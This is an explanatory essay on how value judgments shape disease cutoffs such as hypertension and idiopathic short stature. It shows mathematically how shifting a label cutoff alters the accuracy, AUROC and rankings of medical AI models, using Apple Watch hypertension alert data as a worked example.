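Jerome Wakefield openly includes values in his definition of disorder, which he developed mainly for mental disorders. In his 1992 account, a disorder is a "harmful dysfunction", with harm judged by the standards of the person's culture. A dysfunction occurs when an internal mechanism cannot perform its natural function, which is the effect that explains why people evolved to have that mechanism. Wakefield (2014) agrees with Boorse that a disorder requires a dysfunction and that scientists can identify dysfunctions as a matter of fact.

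For continuous traits, Wakefield considers a level a dysfunction if it falls outside the range that natural selection favoured. Healthy people differ in how easily they get frightened, for example, but he places spontaneous panic attacks outside that range.

### How low is too low?

Schwartz (2007) argues in *Defining Dysfunction* that neither theory solves what he calls the line-drawing problem, which is to explain where low-normal function ends and dysfunction begins. His example is a 70-year-old man whose heart used to push out about 50% of its blood with each beat, which was below the average of 60% but still normal. It now pushes out 20%, and he has heart failure. A theory of dysfunction should help locate the point between 50% and 20% where the dysfunction began.

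Schwartz argues that natural selection cannot supply the line between normal and disorder because it only ranks variants against one another. He imagines five inherited variants with expected reproduction of 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. Selection favours each variant over those that reproduce less, so no point in the series separates favoured variants from the rest. Selection also cannot classify damage from a heart attack, because that damage is not inherited.

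Boorse's theory has a different difficulty. If "abnormal" means about two standard deviations below the mean, then roughly 2% of every reference class is abnormal, however healthy or sick the class is. Yet dementia of the Alzheimer's type affects 16% of people over 85. Schwartz also imagines a generation of 20-year-old men whose hearts all pump out between 50% and 70% of the blood they hold with each beat. The theory would classify the lowest 2% as having a heart dysfunction, even though they are perfectly well.

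Hypertension, like dementia, can be too common for a purely statistical theory to classify as abnormal. By the US definition, more than half of Iranian adults have it. Boorse added a clause under which environmentally caused limits on function are diseases even when everyone has them. That might cover hypertension in a population with an unhealthy diet, but Schwartz points out that it doesn't cover Alzheimer's, which has no clear environmental cause.

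Schwartz's own proposal combines how rare a level of function is with how bad its consequences are. More people count as dysfunctional when the consequences are severe, and fewer when there are none. He illustrates this with two imaginary brain areas that lose cells with age. In one, the lowest-functioning 30% of 70-year-old men have symptoms like those of Parkinson's disease, and in the other only the lowest 2% do. In each case, he would call only the men with symptoms dysfunctional.

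This works well when symptoms begin at a recognisable level. Blood pressure has no such level because the risk rises gradually. Schwartz counts a consequence only if it significantly reduces some activity that has long been standard for the species. He accepts that "significant" is ambiguous and that "there will always be some arbitrariness".

He still hopes that his approach will ease the worry that drawing the line depends on value judgments. An arbitrary line need not express any values. For example, drivers can keep to the left or to the right, and either rule works if everyone follows it. The choice between 130 and 140 is harder to call value-free, because people between the two numbers gain or lose something depending on which one a panel picks.

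### Deciding how much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953) made a general argument about such choices in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want much better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Researchers who follow statistical conventions still make this decision. Testing at the 5% level means accepting a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm when there is no real effect, and Rudner quotes a textbook's admission that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

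*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) extended the argument to earlier stages of research, including the choice of methods and the description of data. Its examples come from studies of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists who reread the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Classifying the borderline slides as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous and could lead to needless regulation, while classifying them as normal could leave people exposed. Labelling a medical dataset is similar work, so if Douglas is right, values can enter a benchmark before anyone runs a model on it.

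Rudner and Douglas's argument is about uncertain facts, and it needs some adapting to apply to a label cutoff. A person's blood pressure may be known to average 134/78, but it is uncertain whether people at this level do better with a diagnosis of hypertension than without one. SPRINT did not settle this for low-risk young adults, so the US panel had to decide how much indirect evidence was enough, which is the kind of decision Rudner describes.

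In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses. Suppose tests on a sample make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability may be high enough for a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys but too low for a doctor who wants to inoculate children. A single decision to accept or reject the batch cannot suit both. Jeffrey thought the scientist should either report the probability and let each user weigh the consequences, or make a separate decision for each use.

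Rudner had anticipated part of this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.99 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.99, and so has decided that the evidence for that figure is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he listed the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also conceded that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, in which physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations as laws without stating a degree of confirmation.

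Jeffrey's advice is easier to apply to a model's output than to an answer key. A model can output a 12% chance of a stroke within ten years, leaving the decision to the doctor and patient. The key to a yes-or-no benchmark has to mark every patient as a case or a non-case, so someone has already made the decision Jeffrey wanted to leave to users.

Asking instead for the probability that the patient has hypertension leaves the same problem. If the patient's blood pressure is known to average 134/78, that probability is 1 under the US rule and 0 under the European one. An answer of 0.5 would describe a split among cardiologists and add no information about the patient.

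Jeffrey's other suggestion, to make a separate decision for each use, is more helpful. It would give a benchmark several answer keys, each tied to a stated purpose or guideline. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Part of her argument concerns the form in which advisers have to report their results, and a yes-or-no label is one of the most restrictive forms.

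### A formula for the cutoff

A short formula can separate the factual part of choosing a cutoff from the part that depends on values. Let *x* be the measurement, *b(x)* the expected benefit of treating someone at *x*, and *h* the burden of treatment, including side effects, cost, time and the worry that comes with a diagnosis. Treatment is worthwhile where *b(x)* > *h*. If the benefit grows steadily as *x* moves further from normal, the justified cutoff is the point where *b(x)* = *h*.

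The figures below are invented. They are based on the assumptions that an untreated person with a systolic pressure of 120 mmHg has a 5% chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, that this risk doubles with every 20 mmHg increase, and that treatment cuts it by a fifth.

| Systolic pressure | Ten-year risk without treatment (invented) | Events prevented per 1,000 people treated (invented) |
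|---|---|---|
| 120 | 5.0% | 10 |
| 130 | 7.1% | 14 |
| 140 | 10.0% | 20 |
| 150 | 14.1% | 28 |

Suppose two guideline panels accept every number in this table. Panel A judges that treating 1,000 people for ten years is as bad as 14 heart attacks or strokes, so its *h* is 14 and its cutoff is 130. Panel B gives more weight to the side effects and inconvenience and sets *h* at 20, so its cutoff is 140. A larger study of heart attacks might make both panels more confident about *b(x)*, but their cutoffs would still differ.

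With these assumptions, *b(x)* = 10 × 2^((x − 120)/20), and solving *b(x)* = *h* gives a cutoff of 120 + 20 × log₂(*h*/10). Doubling the burden always raises the cutoff by 20 mmHg.

Differences in benefit also move the cutoff. If younger adults have a third of the risk at every pressure, *b(x)* is a third as large for them, and their cutoff in Panel A rises by about 32 mmHg, to just over 160. The same *h* then can't justify a single cutoff for both age groups. The US and European guidelines partly allow for this in their advice on drugs, but not in the diagnosis.

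Boorse and Wakefield could object that the formula shows where to treat, not where a disease begins. Both deny that calling a condition a disease settles whether doctors should treat it. They are right, since a doctor can have good reasons to treat a healthy person or to leave a disease untreated. But the US panel justified its definition of hypertension with evidence from treatment trials, so the burden of treatment is relevant to that definition too.

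A trial can measure how many people faint or develop kidney problems on a drug, but not how many fainting episodes are as bad as one stroke. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways decision analysts measure what people think about such trade-offs. In one, the standard gamble, a person chooses between living for some years in a lesser state of health and taking a gamble with a probability *p* of living those years in normal health and a probability 1 − *p* of dying. The value of *p* at which the person has no preference indicates how good they consider the lesser state.

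Answers like these make *h* a fact about a particular person's preferences. That fact differs from person to person, and Yu and colleagues note that a group's combined preferences may not match those of any member. A panel that sets one cutoff for everyone still has to decide whose preferences count, and it can't settle that by surveying preferences again.

### Idiopathic short stature

Children are said to have idiopathic short stature if they are very short for their age and sex and doctors can find no medical cause, so the diagnosis depends heavily on the height cutoff. In July 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved growth hormone for such children if they were at least 2.25 standard deviations below the mean height. If heights follow a normal distribution, about 1.2% of children are that short. The cutoff corresponds to an adult height of roughly 5 feet 3 inches (160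 cm) for men and 4 feet 11 inches (150 cm) for women.

In 2008 the Growth Hormone Research Society and two societies of paediatric endocrinologists published a consensus statement that sets the threshold for idiopathic short stature at 2 standard deviations below mean height, which includes about 2.3% of children. That is nearly twice as many as fall below the FDA's threshold for growth hormone treatment, which is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. A child at 2.1 standard deviations below the mean therefore has idiopathic short stature under the consensus statement but is too tall for the FDA's approved use.

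In a placebo-controlled trial reported by Leschek and colleagues in 2004, children had injections three times a week for about four years on average. Those who received growth hormone ended up about 3.7 cm taller than those on placebo. This estimate is uncertain because the researchers had adult heights for only 33 of the 68 children who entered the trial. In a 2011 review, Deodati and Cianfarani found an average gain of about 4 cm.

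Children treated for short stature have usually had an injection every day for years. Lee and colleagues estimated in 2006 that treating a 10-year-old boy would cost about $100,000 and add 1.9 inches (4.8 cm) to his height, or more than $52,000 per inch.

These studies measure the benefit in centimetres, but using the formula requires knowing what those centimetres are worth. In 2004, Sandberg and colleagues studied 956 American school pupils and found that height made little difference to friendships or popularity. But a typical sample of that size would include only about a dozen children below the FDA's cutoff, so the result is less informative about the shortest children. The trials also do not show that the gain begins to matter at 2.25 standard deviations. To justify that cutoff, one has to believe that a few extra centimetres are worth more to shorter children, and that at this height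 they become worth the injections and the money.

In 1990, David Allen and Norman Fost illustrated the dispute over disorder with two boys, both expected to reach an adult height of about 160 cm. Johnny lacks growth hormone because of a brain tumour. Billy makes normal amounts of it and has very short parents. Under Boorse's theory, only Johnny has a disease, because a part of his body is failing at its function. Wakefield's theory leads to the same conclusion, since Billy may suffer from being short but has no known dysfunction. Yet both boys will be the same height and face the same obstacles.

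Supporters of treatment see no reason to help Johnny and refuse Billy if both stand to gain. They can add that some children whose short stature has no known cause may have a genetic condition that nobody has found yet. Critics reply that Billy's difficulties come from other people's attitudes to short men, which injections will not change. They also point out that a cutoff based on standard deviations will always select the shortest 1.2% of children, however tall children become. This is a clinical example of Schwartz's problem of healthy populations.

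In 2016 the US Pediatric Endocrine Society recommended against routinely treating every child below the FDA's cutoff. It advised doctors to decide with each family, after considering the physical and psychological burden of being short and the risks and benefits of the hormone. In the formula's terms, the Society used the cutoff to limit who may be considered for treatment and left *h* to the family.

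### One boy and three points of view

Yu and colleagues use growth hormone to show how values enter the advice of AI models. They describe a 14-year-old boy who has always been at the 10th percentile for height, which makes him too tall for either definition of idiopathic short stature. His hormone level peaks at 8 in a stimulation test. A normal result is above 10 in the United States but above 7 in many other countries, so whether he is classified as having growth hormone deficiency depends on the cutoff used. Yu and colleagues think the differing interests of those involved contribute at least as much to the controversy over treating him. The boy might feel that even a possible 2 cm of extra height is worth two years of daily injections, while his doctor or insurer might disagree.

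They gave the case to GPT-4, then one of the leading language models, and asked it to respond as the treating physician, as the insurance company and as the boy's parents. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports that GPT-4 recommended the hormone in the role of an endocrinologist, but gave a scientifically grounded argument for refusing to pay in the role of the insurer.

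This was a demonstration with a single case, and the prompts told the model whose side to take. A human consultant could also have argued each side on request. But both answers were medically defensible, so a benchmark with one correct recommendation would have to favour one of the parties. Removing the role from the prompt does not remove the values, according to Yu and colleagues. The model then gives a default recommendation, which reflects its training data and the people who guided its training. For InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, about 40 contractors wrote and ranked answers.

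Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, a co-author of the article, later compared how AI models prioritized patients with how he did. According to Harvard Magazine, he took 200 pairs of patients from 1,000 simulated cases and decided which patient in each pair should come first. He then gave the same choices to GPT-4, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. All three did well on straightforward pairs but agreed with him much less often when both patients had urgent needs. Gemini came closest to his decisions. Claude was consistent when he repeated a question, while GPT-4 sometimes contradicted itself. When he showed the models examples of his decisions, GPT-4's choices moved closer to his and Claude's moved further away.

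Newer models have replaced all of these, so the rankings are out of date. Testing newer models would not remove the limitation of having Kohane as the only expert. A model that disagreed with him might have misjudged the medicine or might have weighed the patients' needs differently. A model that contradicts itself has a problem in either case. Kohane has since begun the Human Values Project, which compares models' decisions with those of different communities, including some in rural India and in Chinese and American cities.

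### Professional consensus as the fact to score against

A benchmark builder can accept that cutoffs depend on values and still defend a single answer key. Tax rates depend on political values, but an exam in tax law has correct answers. Similarly, a blood pressure of 134/78 is stage 1 hypertension under the current US guideline, and a model that advises American doctors should be able to state this. Guideline panels are also better placed than benchmark builders to judge the burden of treatment, because their members have clinical experience. The panels also publish their reasons, so critics can challenge them.

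*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* argues that a diagnosis is correct when it agrees with a professional standard, which can change. It draws on Ludwik Fleck, who argued in 1935 that scientists produce facts within communities that share instruments, training and habits of thought. On this view, once a doctor has applied the guideline for hypertension correctly, there is no deeper truth about the label to appeal to. That seems right about the label, but the argument does not extend to strokes, because a committee does not decide whether someone has had a stroke.

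The defence works for any question that names its standard. If a model is asked to apply the 2025 US guideline to a reading of 134/78 and answers "elevated blood pressure", it has made an error, and marking it wrong is fair. High scores on such questions are evidence that a model can apply the guideline.

Scores on these benchmarks are not evidence that patients benefit from the labels a guideline gives them. Moynihan and colleagues found that a panel can agree on a cutoff without having measured its harms. If a model's answers differ from the answer key because it gives more weight to side effects, its lower score does not show a gap in medical knowledge.

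The defence also works only if there is a single consensus, and for hypertension there are at least two. A builder may still have a good reason to prefer the US key, such as that the model will be used in American hospitals. But if the question gives only the blood pressure reading and asks for a diagnosis, a builder who marks "elevated blood pressure" wrong has chosen the American definition over the other.

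## How much can a measured score change when the cutoff moves?

Choosing the American definition of hypertension over the European one changes the correct answer only for people whose blood pressure falls between the two cutoffs. The effect on a model's score depends on how many of these people the benchmark contains and how many of them the model labels hypertensive. Anyone with the measurements and the model's outputs can count both.

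The calculations below assume that the outputs stay fixed. Nobody retrains the model, moves its operating point or tells it which guideline to follow.

### The limit on accuracy

Accuracy is the share of people for whom the model's yes-or-no output matches the label. Suppose a builder lowers the label cutoff, so that everyone in the reclassified group turns from a non-case into a case. The people in this group whom the model flags used to count as false alarms and now count as correct. Those it leaves unflagged used to count as correct and are now missed cases. Let *f* be the share of everyone tested who is in the group and flagged, and *u* the share who is in the group and unflagged. Then:

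change in accuracy = *f* − *u*

Raising the cutoff has the opposite effect, *u* − *f*. The two shares add up to *r*, the reclassified group's share of everyone tested. Accuracy therefore can't change by more than *r* in either direction, and it changes by exactly *r* only if the model flags everyone in the group or no one.

In the table of 100 invented adults near the start of this reference, 20 have a systolic pressure of 130–139. At an operating point of 0.5, the model flags 10 of them and not the other 10, so *f* − *u* is zero and accuracy is 80% under both the European and the US cutoff. Sensitivity and positive predictive value change a lot between the two cutoffs, so a stable accuracy can hide large changes in the kinds of error a model makes.

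At an operating point of 0.3, the model flags 16 of the 20, so lowering the cutoff from 140 to 130 raises its accuracy by 12 percentage points, from 68% to 80%.

When one definition covers everyone the other covers and more, *r* is the difference between the two prevalences, so published surveys give the limit before anyone runs a model. Switching between 140/90 and 130/80 could change accuracy by at most 13.7 points in a benchmark that matched the US adult population, and by at most 23.8 in one that matched Iran's. For prediabetes in the middle-aged Americans whom Warren, Pankow and colleagues studied, the limit is about 27 points between the WHO's and the ADA's fasting glucose ranges, and about 10 points between the two HbA1c ranges. Most models' scores will change by less, because the models flag some of the people whom only one definition covers and not others.

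Switching to a different test can relabel far more people than the change in prevalence suggests. Of the people in the DECODE surveys who met at least one glucose cutoff for diabetes, only 28% met both. Replacing the fasting test with the two-hour test would therefore change the label of the other 72%, although the share of this group counted as cases would fall only from 69% to 60%. To find the change in accuracy, one has to apply the formula to new and former cases separately and add the results. The same method applies to rival definitions of sepsis, which combine several measurements.

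### When two models change places

Since *u* = *r* − *f*, lowering the cutoff changes a model's accuracy by 2*f* − *r*. For two models A and B tested on the same people, *r* is the same and drops out when we subtract one change from the other:

change in A's lead over B = 2(*f*_A − *f*_B)

The factor of two arises because B loses a point and A gains one for each person in the group whom only A flags. People whom both models flag, or neither does, don't affect the gap.

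The two operating points in the invented example can stand in for two models, a high-threshold one that alerts at 0.5 and a low-threshold one that alerts at 0.3. With the label cutoff at 140, the high-threshold model leads 80% to 68%. It flags 10 people in the reclassified group and the low-threshold model flags 16, so lowering the cutoff to 130 changes the high-threshold model's lead by 2 × (10 − 16) = −12 points, and the two models tie at 80%. If the low-threshold model had flagged one more person in that group, it would have trailed by 13 points under the European cutoff (140) and led by one point under the American cutoff (130).

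Model B overtakes model A when the cutoff falls if 2(*f*_B − *f*_A) is larger than A's original lead. The difference between *f*_B and *f*_A can't exceed *r*, so a lead of more than 2*r* can't be overturned. Small leads are much easier to overturn. On a test set of 1,000 people, a one-point lead is 10 correct answers, and the trailing model overtakes the leader if it flags six more people in the reclassified group than the leader does.

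Lowering the cutoff favours models that flag more of the people near it, and raising it does the opposite. Two models could have learned equally well how blood pressure affects the pulse signal and still rank differently because their developers set different thresholds for flagging someone. A ranking by accuracy against a single answer key therefore partly reflects which developer's threshold better matched the guideline the benchmark's builder used.

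### AUROC moves too

AUROC does not depend on the operating point, but it still depends on the label cutoff. *Evaluating the diagnostic powers of variables and their linear combinations* (2011) expresses AUROC as AUC(*c*), a function of the cutoff *c* that separates diseased from healthy on a continuous reference measurement.

We can calculate the size of the effect if the measurement and the model's score follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *ρ*. We scale both to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and place the label cutoff at the median, so a person is a case if their measurement *X* is above 0. If we draw two people at random, with measurements *X*₁ and *X*₂ and scores *S*₁ and *S*₂, AUROC is the probability that *S*₁ is greater than *S*₂, given that the first person is a case and the second is not.

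The chance that the first person is a case and the second a non-case is 1/4. AUROC is therefore four times the probability that *S*₁ − *S*₂, *X*₁ and −*X*₂ are all positive. The two scores are independent, so *S*₁ − *S*₂ has a standard deviation of √2 and a correlation of *ρ*/√2 with both *X*₁ and −*X*₂. *X*₁ and −*X*₂ come from different people, so their correlation is zero.

For three normal variables with mean zero, the probability that all are positive is 1/8 plus 1/(4π) times the sum of the arcsines of their three correlations, a standard result that *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) sets out. Here the sum is 2·arcsin(*ρ*/√2), which gives:

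AUROC = 1/2 + (2/π)·arcsin(*ρ*/√2)

The AUROC is 0.5 for a useless score (*ρ* = 0), about 0.78 at *ρ* = 0.6, and 1 for a perfect score (*ρ* = 1).

For other cutoffs there is no formula this simple, but Wray, Yang and colleagues (2010) give a good approximation in *The Genetic Interpretation of Area under the ROC Curve in Genomic Profiling*. They developed it for genetic risk scores, where a person falls ill if an underlying "liability" exceeds a threshold, but the same mathematics applies to blood pressure and a label cutoff. They treat the scores of cases and non-cases as two normal distributions and calculate the mean and variance of each.

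If the top 5% of people are cases, their measurements average 2.06 standard deviations above the population mean, while everyone else's average 0.11 below it. With a correlation of 0.6 between measurement and score, the average scores are 1.24 for cases and −0.07 for non-cases, with variances of about 0.69 and 0.93. The probability that a random case outscores a random non-case is about 0.85. The same method gives 0.82 when the top 10% are cases and 0.79 when the top 25% are. With the cutoff at the median, it gives 0.78, which matches the exact answer.

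The model is no better when it scores 0.85 than when it scores 0.78, because its outputs have the same correlation with the measurement at every cutoff. The score changes because the cases become easier or harder to tell from the non-cases. Many of both fall close to the line when the cutoff is at the median, whereas a typical case is much further from a typical non-case when the cutoff is at the top 5%.

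Moving the label cutoff can change AUROC because it changes which kinds of people count as cases. Researchers often describe AUROC as independent of prevalence, which is true when a sample simply includes more cases of the same kind. Wray and colleagues point out that, for a given disease, AUROC is the same whether a sample contains cases and controls in equal numbers or in their natural proportions.

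The contrast is larger when the test's operating point is fixed. Wray and colleagues compare a condition that affects half the population with one that affects 1%, where genetic liability has the same distribution for both. Flagging everyone with a genetic liability of at least 1 finds 26% of people with the common condition and 99% of those with the rare one. The test flags the same share of the population in both cases, and only the threshold for illness differs.

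Actual guideline changes can affect AUROC much less. Under the normal model with a correlation of 0.6, raising prevalence from 31.9% to 45.6%, as the 2017 US guideline did for hypertension, lowers AUROC only from about 0.786 to 0.780. AUROC barely changes as the cutoff moves near the median but changes faster towards the extremes, so moving the cutoff can have a larger effect for rarer conditions.

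Real data may not follow the normal model, and moving the cutoff can then change AUROC in the opposite direction from the one the model predicts. In the table of 100 invented adults, AUROC is higher when 45% are cases (0.86) than when 25% are (0.84). Rankings by AUROC can also reverse. This can't happen under the normal model, because the score with the higher correlation has the higher AUROC at every cutoff.

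In a hypothetical test set, equal numbers of people have low, middling and high blood pressure. Model A scores the high group above everyone else but does not separate the other two groups. Model B scores the low group below everyone else but does not separate the middling and high groups. If only the high group counts as cases, A has an AUROC of 1 and B has 0.75. If the middling group counts as cases too, A falls to 0.75 and B rises to 1.

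### The Apple Watch alert under three cutoffs

Apple's hypertension alert is a good real-world example because Apple (2025) published its results separately for each blood pressure category. The watch records 60-second pulse signals about every two hours while the wearer sits still, and a machine learning model gives each signal a risk score. The software averages the scores from waking hours over 30 days and sends an alert if the average passes a threshold, called the operating point. Apple chose this threshold to keep false alarms low, so the alert misses many people with hypertension.

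To validate the alert, Apple enrolled 2,229 adults who had not been diagnosed with hypertension. They wore the watch for at least 12 hours a day and measured their blood pressure at home with an arm cuff, twice a day for 30 days. The main analysis covers the 1,863 people who supplied enough data. Apple sorted their average readings into categories based on the 2017 US guideline, with limits adapted to home measurement.

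| Category by average home reading | People | Alerts | Share alerted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: below 120 and below 80 | 970 | 46 | 4.7% |
| Elevated: 120–129 and below 80 | 308 | 53 | 17.2% |
| Stage 1: 130–134 or 80–84 | 304 | 90 | 29.6% |
| Stage 2: 135 or more, or 85 or more | 281 | 151 | 53.7% |
| Total | 1,863 | 340 | 18.3% |

Apple counts stages 1 and 2 as hypertension, and so does the FDA (2025) in its clearance summary. European guidance sets a higher threshold for home readings. The European Society of Cardiology's patient guide, *Management of Elevated Blood Pressure and Hypertension* (2025), puts the threshold for hypertension at 140/90 in a doctor's office and 135/85 at home. Apple's stage 2 also begins at 135/85. *Home blood pressure monitoring*, a Korean position statement, explains that European guidelines use a lower threshold at home because home readings are usually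 lower than clinic readings.

We can use the counts to score the same 340 alerts under the US cutoff, the European home cutoff and a looser cutoff that starts at elevated blood pressure. No guideline classifies elevated blood pressure as hypertension, but a benchmark could reasonably test whether a model finds everyone whose blood pressure is above normal. The final column gives the accuracy of a hypothetical watch that never alerts anyone.

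| Cases start at | Cases | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Accuracy if the watch never alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevated | 893 | 65.4% | 32.9% | 95.3% | 86.5% | 52.1% |
| Stage 1 (US) | 585 | 76.2% | 41.2% | 92.3% | 70.9% | 68.6% |
| Stage 2 (European home cutoff) | 281 | 82.9% | 53.7% | 88.1% | 44.4% | 84.9% |

The stage 1 row contains Apple's main results. Apple also reported the 95.3% specificity for people with normal pressure and the 53.7% sensitivity for stage 2. The other figures in the elevated and stage 2 rows are recalculated from Apple's counts.

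Positive predictive value can only fall or stay level as the label cutoff rises, because the number of alerts is fixed and fewer of them go to people who still count as cases. Sensitivity rises here because the watch alerts a larger share of people in each higher category. Moving the cutoff from stage 1 to stage 2 turns the 304 mildest cases, only 30% of whom the watch had alerted, into non-cases. Their alerts then count as false alarms, which lowers specificity.

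Sensitivity can rise or fall when a condition becomes rarer, depending on why it became rarer. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) simulate tests whose sensitivity falls. They keep the definition of disease fixed and move the whole population towards health, so the remaining cases are mostly mild and easier to miss. Raising the label cutoff also makes the condition rarer, but the remaining cases are more severe.

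Under the US cutoff, the real watch scores 7.6 points higher than the silent one, but under the European home cutoff it scores 2.0 points lower. The formula for two models gives the same reversal. The real watch alerts 90 people in the stage 1 group, or 4.8% of everyone tested, and the silent watch alerts none. Raising the cutoff past this group therefore shifts the comparison in favour of the silent watch by twice that share, or 9.7 points. Both watches become more accurate, the silent one by 16.3 points and the real one by 6.7.

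The watch gets more answers right than a watch that never alerts only if more than half of its alerts are true, because each true alert adds a correct answer and each false alert removes one. At the European cutoff, only 151 of its 340 alerts are true, so it gets fewer answers right.

This doesn't make a silent watch a better product, since it would find none of the 281 people with the highest blood pressure. Plain accuracy treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, so when most people are non-cases, a model can score well by never flagging anyone. At the European cutoff, the real watch finds 151 cases and raises 189 false alarms, so even there it is the better choice for anyone who thinks a missed case is more than about 1.25 times as bad as a false alarm. The average of sensitivity and specificity is 50% for the silent watch at every cutoff and 64%, 67% and 71% for the real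 one, so the real watch always ranks higher on that measure.

The margin behind the reversal is also fairly small. With only 340 alerts, the 95% confidence interval around the positive predictive value of 44.4% runs from roughly 39% to just under 50%, so the two watches could have tied in a somewhat different sample.

The scores also depend on the mix of people in the sample. Apple enrolled a general group without known risk factors and a second group at risk of hypertension because of earlier readings or other factors. The accuracy and predictive values in the table are for the combined sample, and they would differ in a sample with fewer people at risk. The share of people reclassified would also differ. It is 16.3% in this trial, even though the stage 1 range for home systolic pressure is only 5 mmHg wide.

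Apple also developed the alert with the US definition in mind. The *Review Summary* (2026) of the PMDA, Japan's medical device regulator, gives the trial's goals as a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 90%. The watch exceeded both under the US cutoff. Its recalculated specificity under the European home cutoff is 88.1%, which is below the goal, but Apple could have set a higher operating point if it had designed the alert for that cutoff. The recalculation shows how the existing alerts score under the European cutoff, not how well the sensor could detect hypertension with alerts designed for it.

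The blood pressure log that accompanies the alert classifies readings by either American or European guidelines, so the same readings can confirm an alert under one guideline but not the other.

European guidance starts elevated blood pressure at a diastolic pressure of 70, but Apple's published normal category includes everyone with a systolic pressure below 120 and a diastolic pressure below 80. Scoring the watch against the European elevated category would therefore require the individual readings.

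### What an alert means for US adults

In a February 2026 research letter in *JAMA*, Jordana Cohen of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues estimated what these alerts would mean across the US population. They applied the sensitivity and specificity from Apple's validation study to a national health survey from 2017 to 2020. According to HCPLive's *Apple Watch Hypertension Notifications May Give False Reassurance*, they included 3,983 people who matched the alert's intended users, representing 127 million adults. These people were 22 or older, not pregnant, not on blood pressure drugs and not aware of having hypertension.

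An estimated 69.1% of people who got an alert had hypertension (the positive predictive value). Among people who got no alert, 79.0% did not have it. These figures imply that about 295 in every 1,000 eligible adults have undiagnosed hypertension by the US definition. The watch would alert about 122 of them and miss 173, and it would send false alarms to about 54 of the other 705.

The meaning of an alert varies with how common undiagnosed hypertension is in a person's group. The calculation multiplies the odds of hypertension before the alert by a likelihood ratio, which is the alert rate among people with the condition divided by the rate among people without it. Lin (2026), in *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*, gives this ratio as 5.35, and as 0.64 for the absence of an alert. (Lin's article has the watch finding 214 of 585 people with hypertension, but Apple's count is 241, which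 matches the 41.2% sensitivity that Lin also gives.)

For adults aged 60 or over, the starting probability is 45%, or odds of 0.82. Multiplying those odds by 5.35 gives odds of 4.4, or a probability of 81%. The table shows the estimates for four groups, as reported in the University of Utah's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability to Detect Undiagnosed High Blood Pressure* (2026).

| Group | Probability of hypertension before the result | After an alert | After no alert |
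|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |

For an older person, an alert is strong evidence of hypertension, but Cohen told MedTech Dive that the absence of an alert "provides limited reassurance", particularly for older and higher-risk adults, and that measurement with a cuff remains essential. Among adults under 30, slightly fewer than half of alerts are true, so a watch that never alerted would match or beat the real one on overall accuracy, even under the US cutoff. The confidence interval for the share of true alerts runs from 39% to 56%, so the real watch could instead be more accurate.

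The estimates for separate groups are less certain than the overall one. They all match a single pair of likelihood ratios, as if the watch worked equally well for everyone. But after adjusting for other differences, including blood pressure, Apple found that sensitivity in people under 60 was 0.69 times that in older people, while specificity was 1.09 times as high. Usher-Smith and colleagues warn that recalculating predictive values for a new prevalence only partly corrects for a change of population, because sensitivity and specificity usually change too. In their hypothetical example, a doctor who relies on a study of clear-cut hospital cases expects 78% of positive results to be true, but the figure from a study in the general population is 50%.

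The estimates also cover a single 30-day period. According to the FDA summary, long-term specificity was 86.4% in a two-year study with six such periods, compared with 92.3% in the main trial. Someone without hypertension who keeps the feature on is therefore more likely to get a false alarm eventually than the *JAMA* figures suggest, though someone with hypertension also has more chances to get a correct alert.

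All these probabilities use the US guideline's definition of hypertension. Under the European definition, the same people would get the same alerts, but fewer would count as true, so the 69.1% would fall. It would probably fall most among young adults, who more often have hypertension only by the lower cutoff. In the Nepalese survey, three-quarters of the adults under 30 who had hypertension at 130/80 did not have it at 140/90.

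### When the cutoff matters little

If almost nobody in a test set falls between two cutoffs, the choice between them can barely affect accuracy. Usher-Smith and colleagues show how much the distribution of people matters in two simulations, each with 20% cases. When the measurement follows a single bell curve, with many people near the cutoff, the test has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. When sick and healthy people form two well-separated groups, the figures are 98% and 99%. With separated groups, a benchmark builder could also move the cutoff some distance without relabelling many people.

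This kind of stability is less informative if people near the cutoff are missing only because of how researchers chose the sample. *Effects of disease severity distribution on the performance of quantitative diagnostic methods* contrasts a sample of very sick and very healthy people, in which accuracy comes close to 100%, with samples of intermediate patients, in which the same methods agree less well. A blood pressure benchmark that compared patients in hypertensive crisis with young athletes would give almost the same score with a cutoff of 130 as with 140. But it would reveal little about how a model handles someone at 134/78, and such people are common among smartwatch buyers. Dropping readings near the cutoff from a test set causes the same problem.

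Moving the cutoff can reclassify many people without changing the difference in accuracy between two models. If each model flags 40% of the reclassified group, their accuracies change by the same amount, even if they flag different people. This is most likely when one model is a modest revision of the other and uses a similar operating point. The FDA cleared Apple's plan to update its alert without a new application for each change, provided that tests show the new version is no worse than the original. If both versions alert about the same number of people with home readings between the US and European cutoffs, the difference in their accuracy will be about the same under either definition. There is less reason to expect similar numbers from different developers' models, and the only way to check is to count how many people in that range each model flags.

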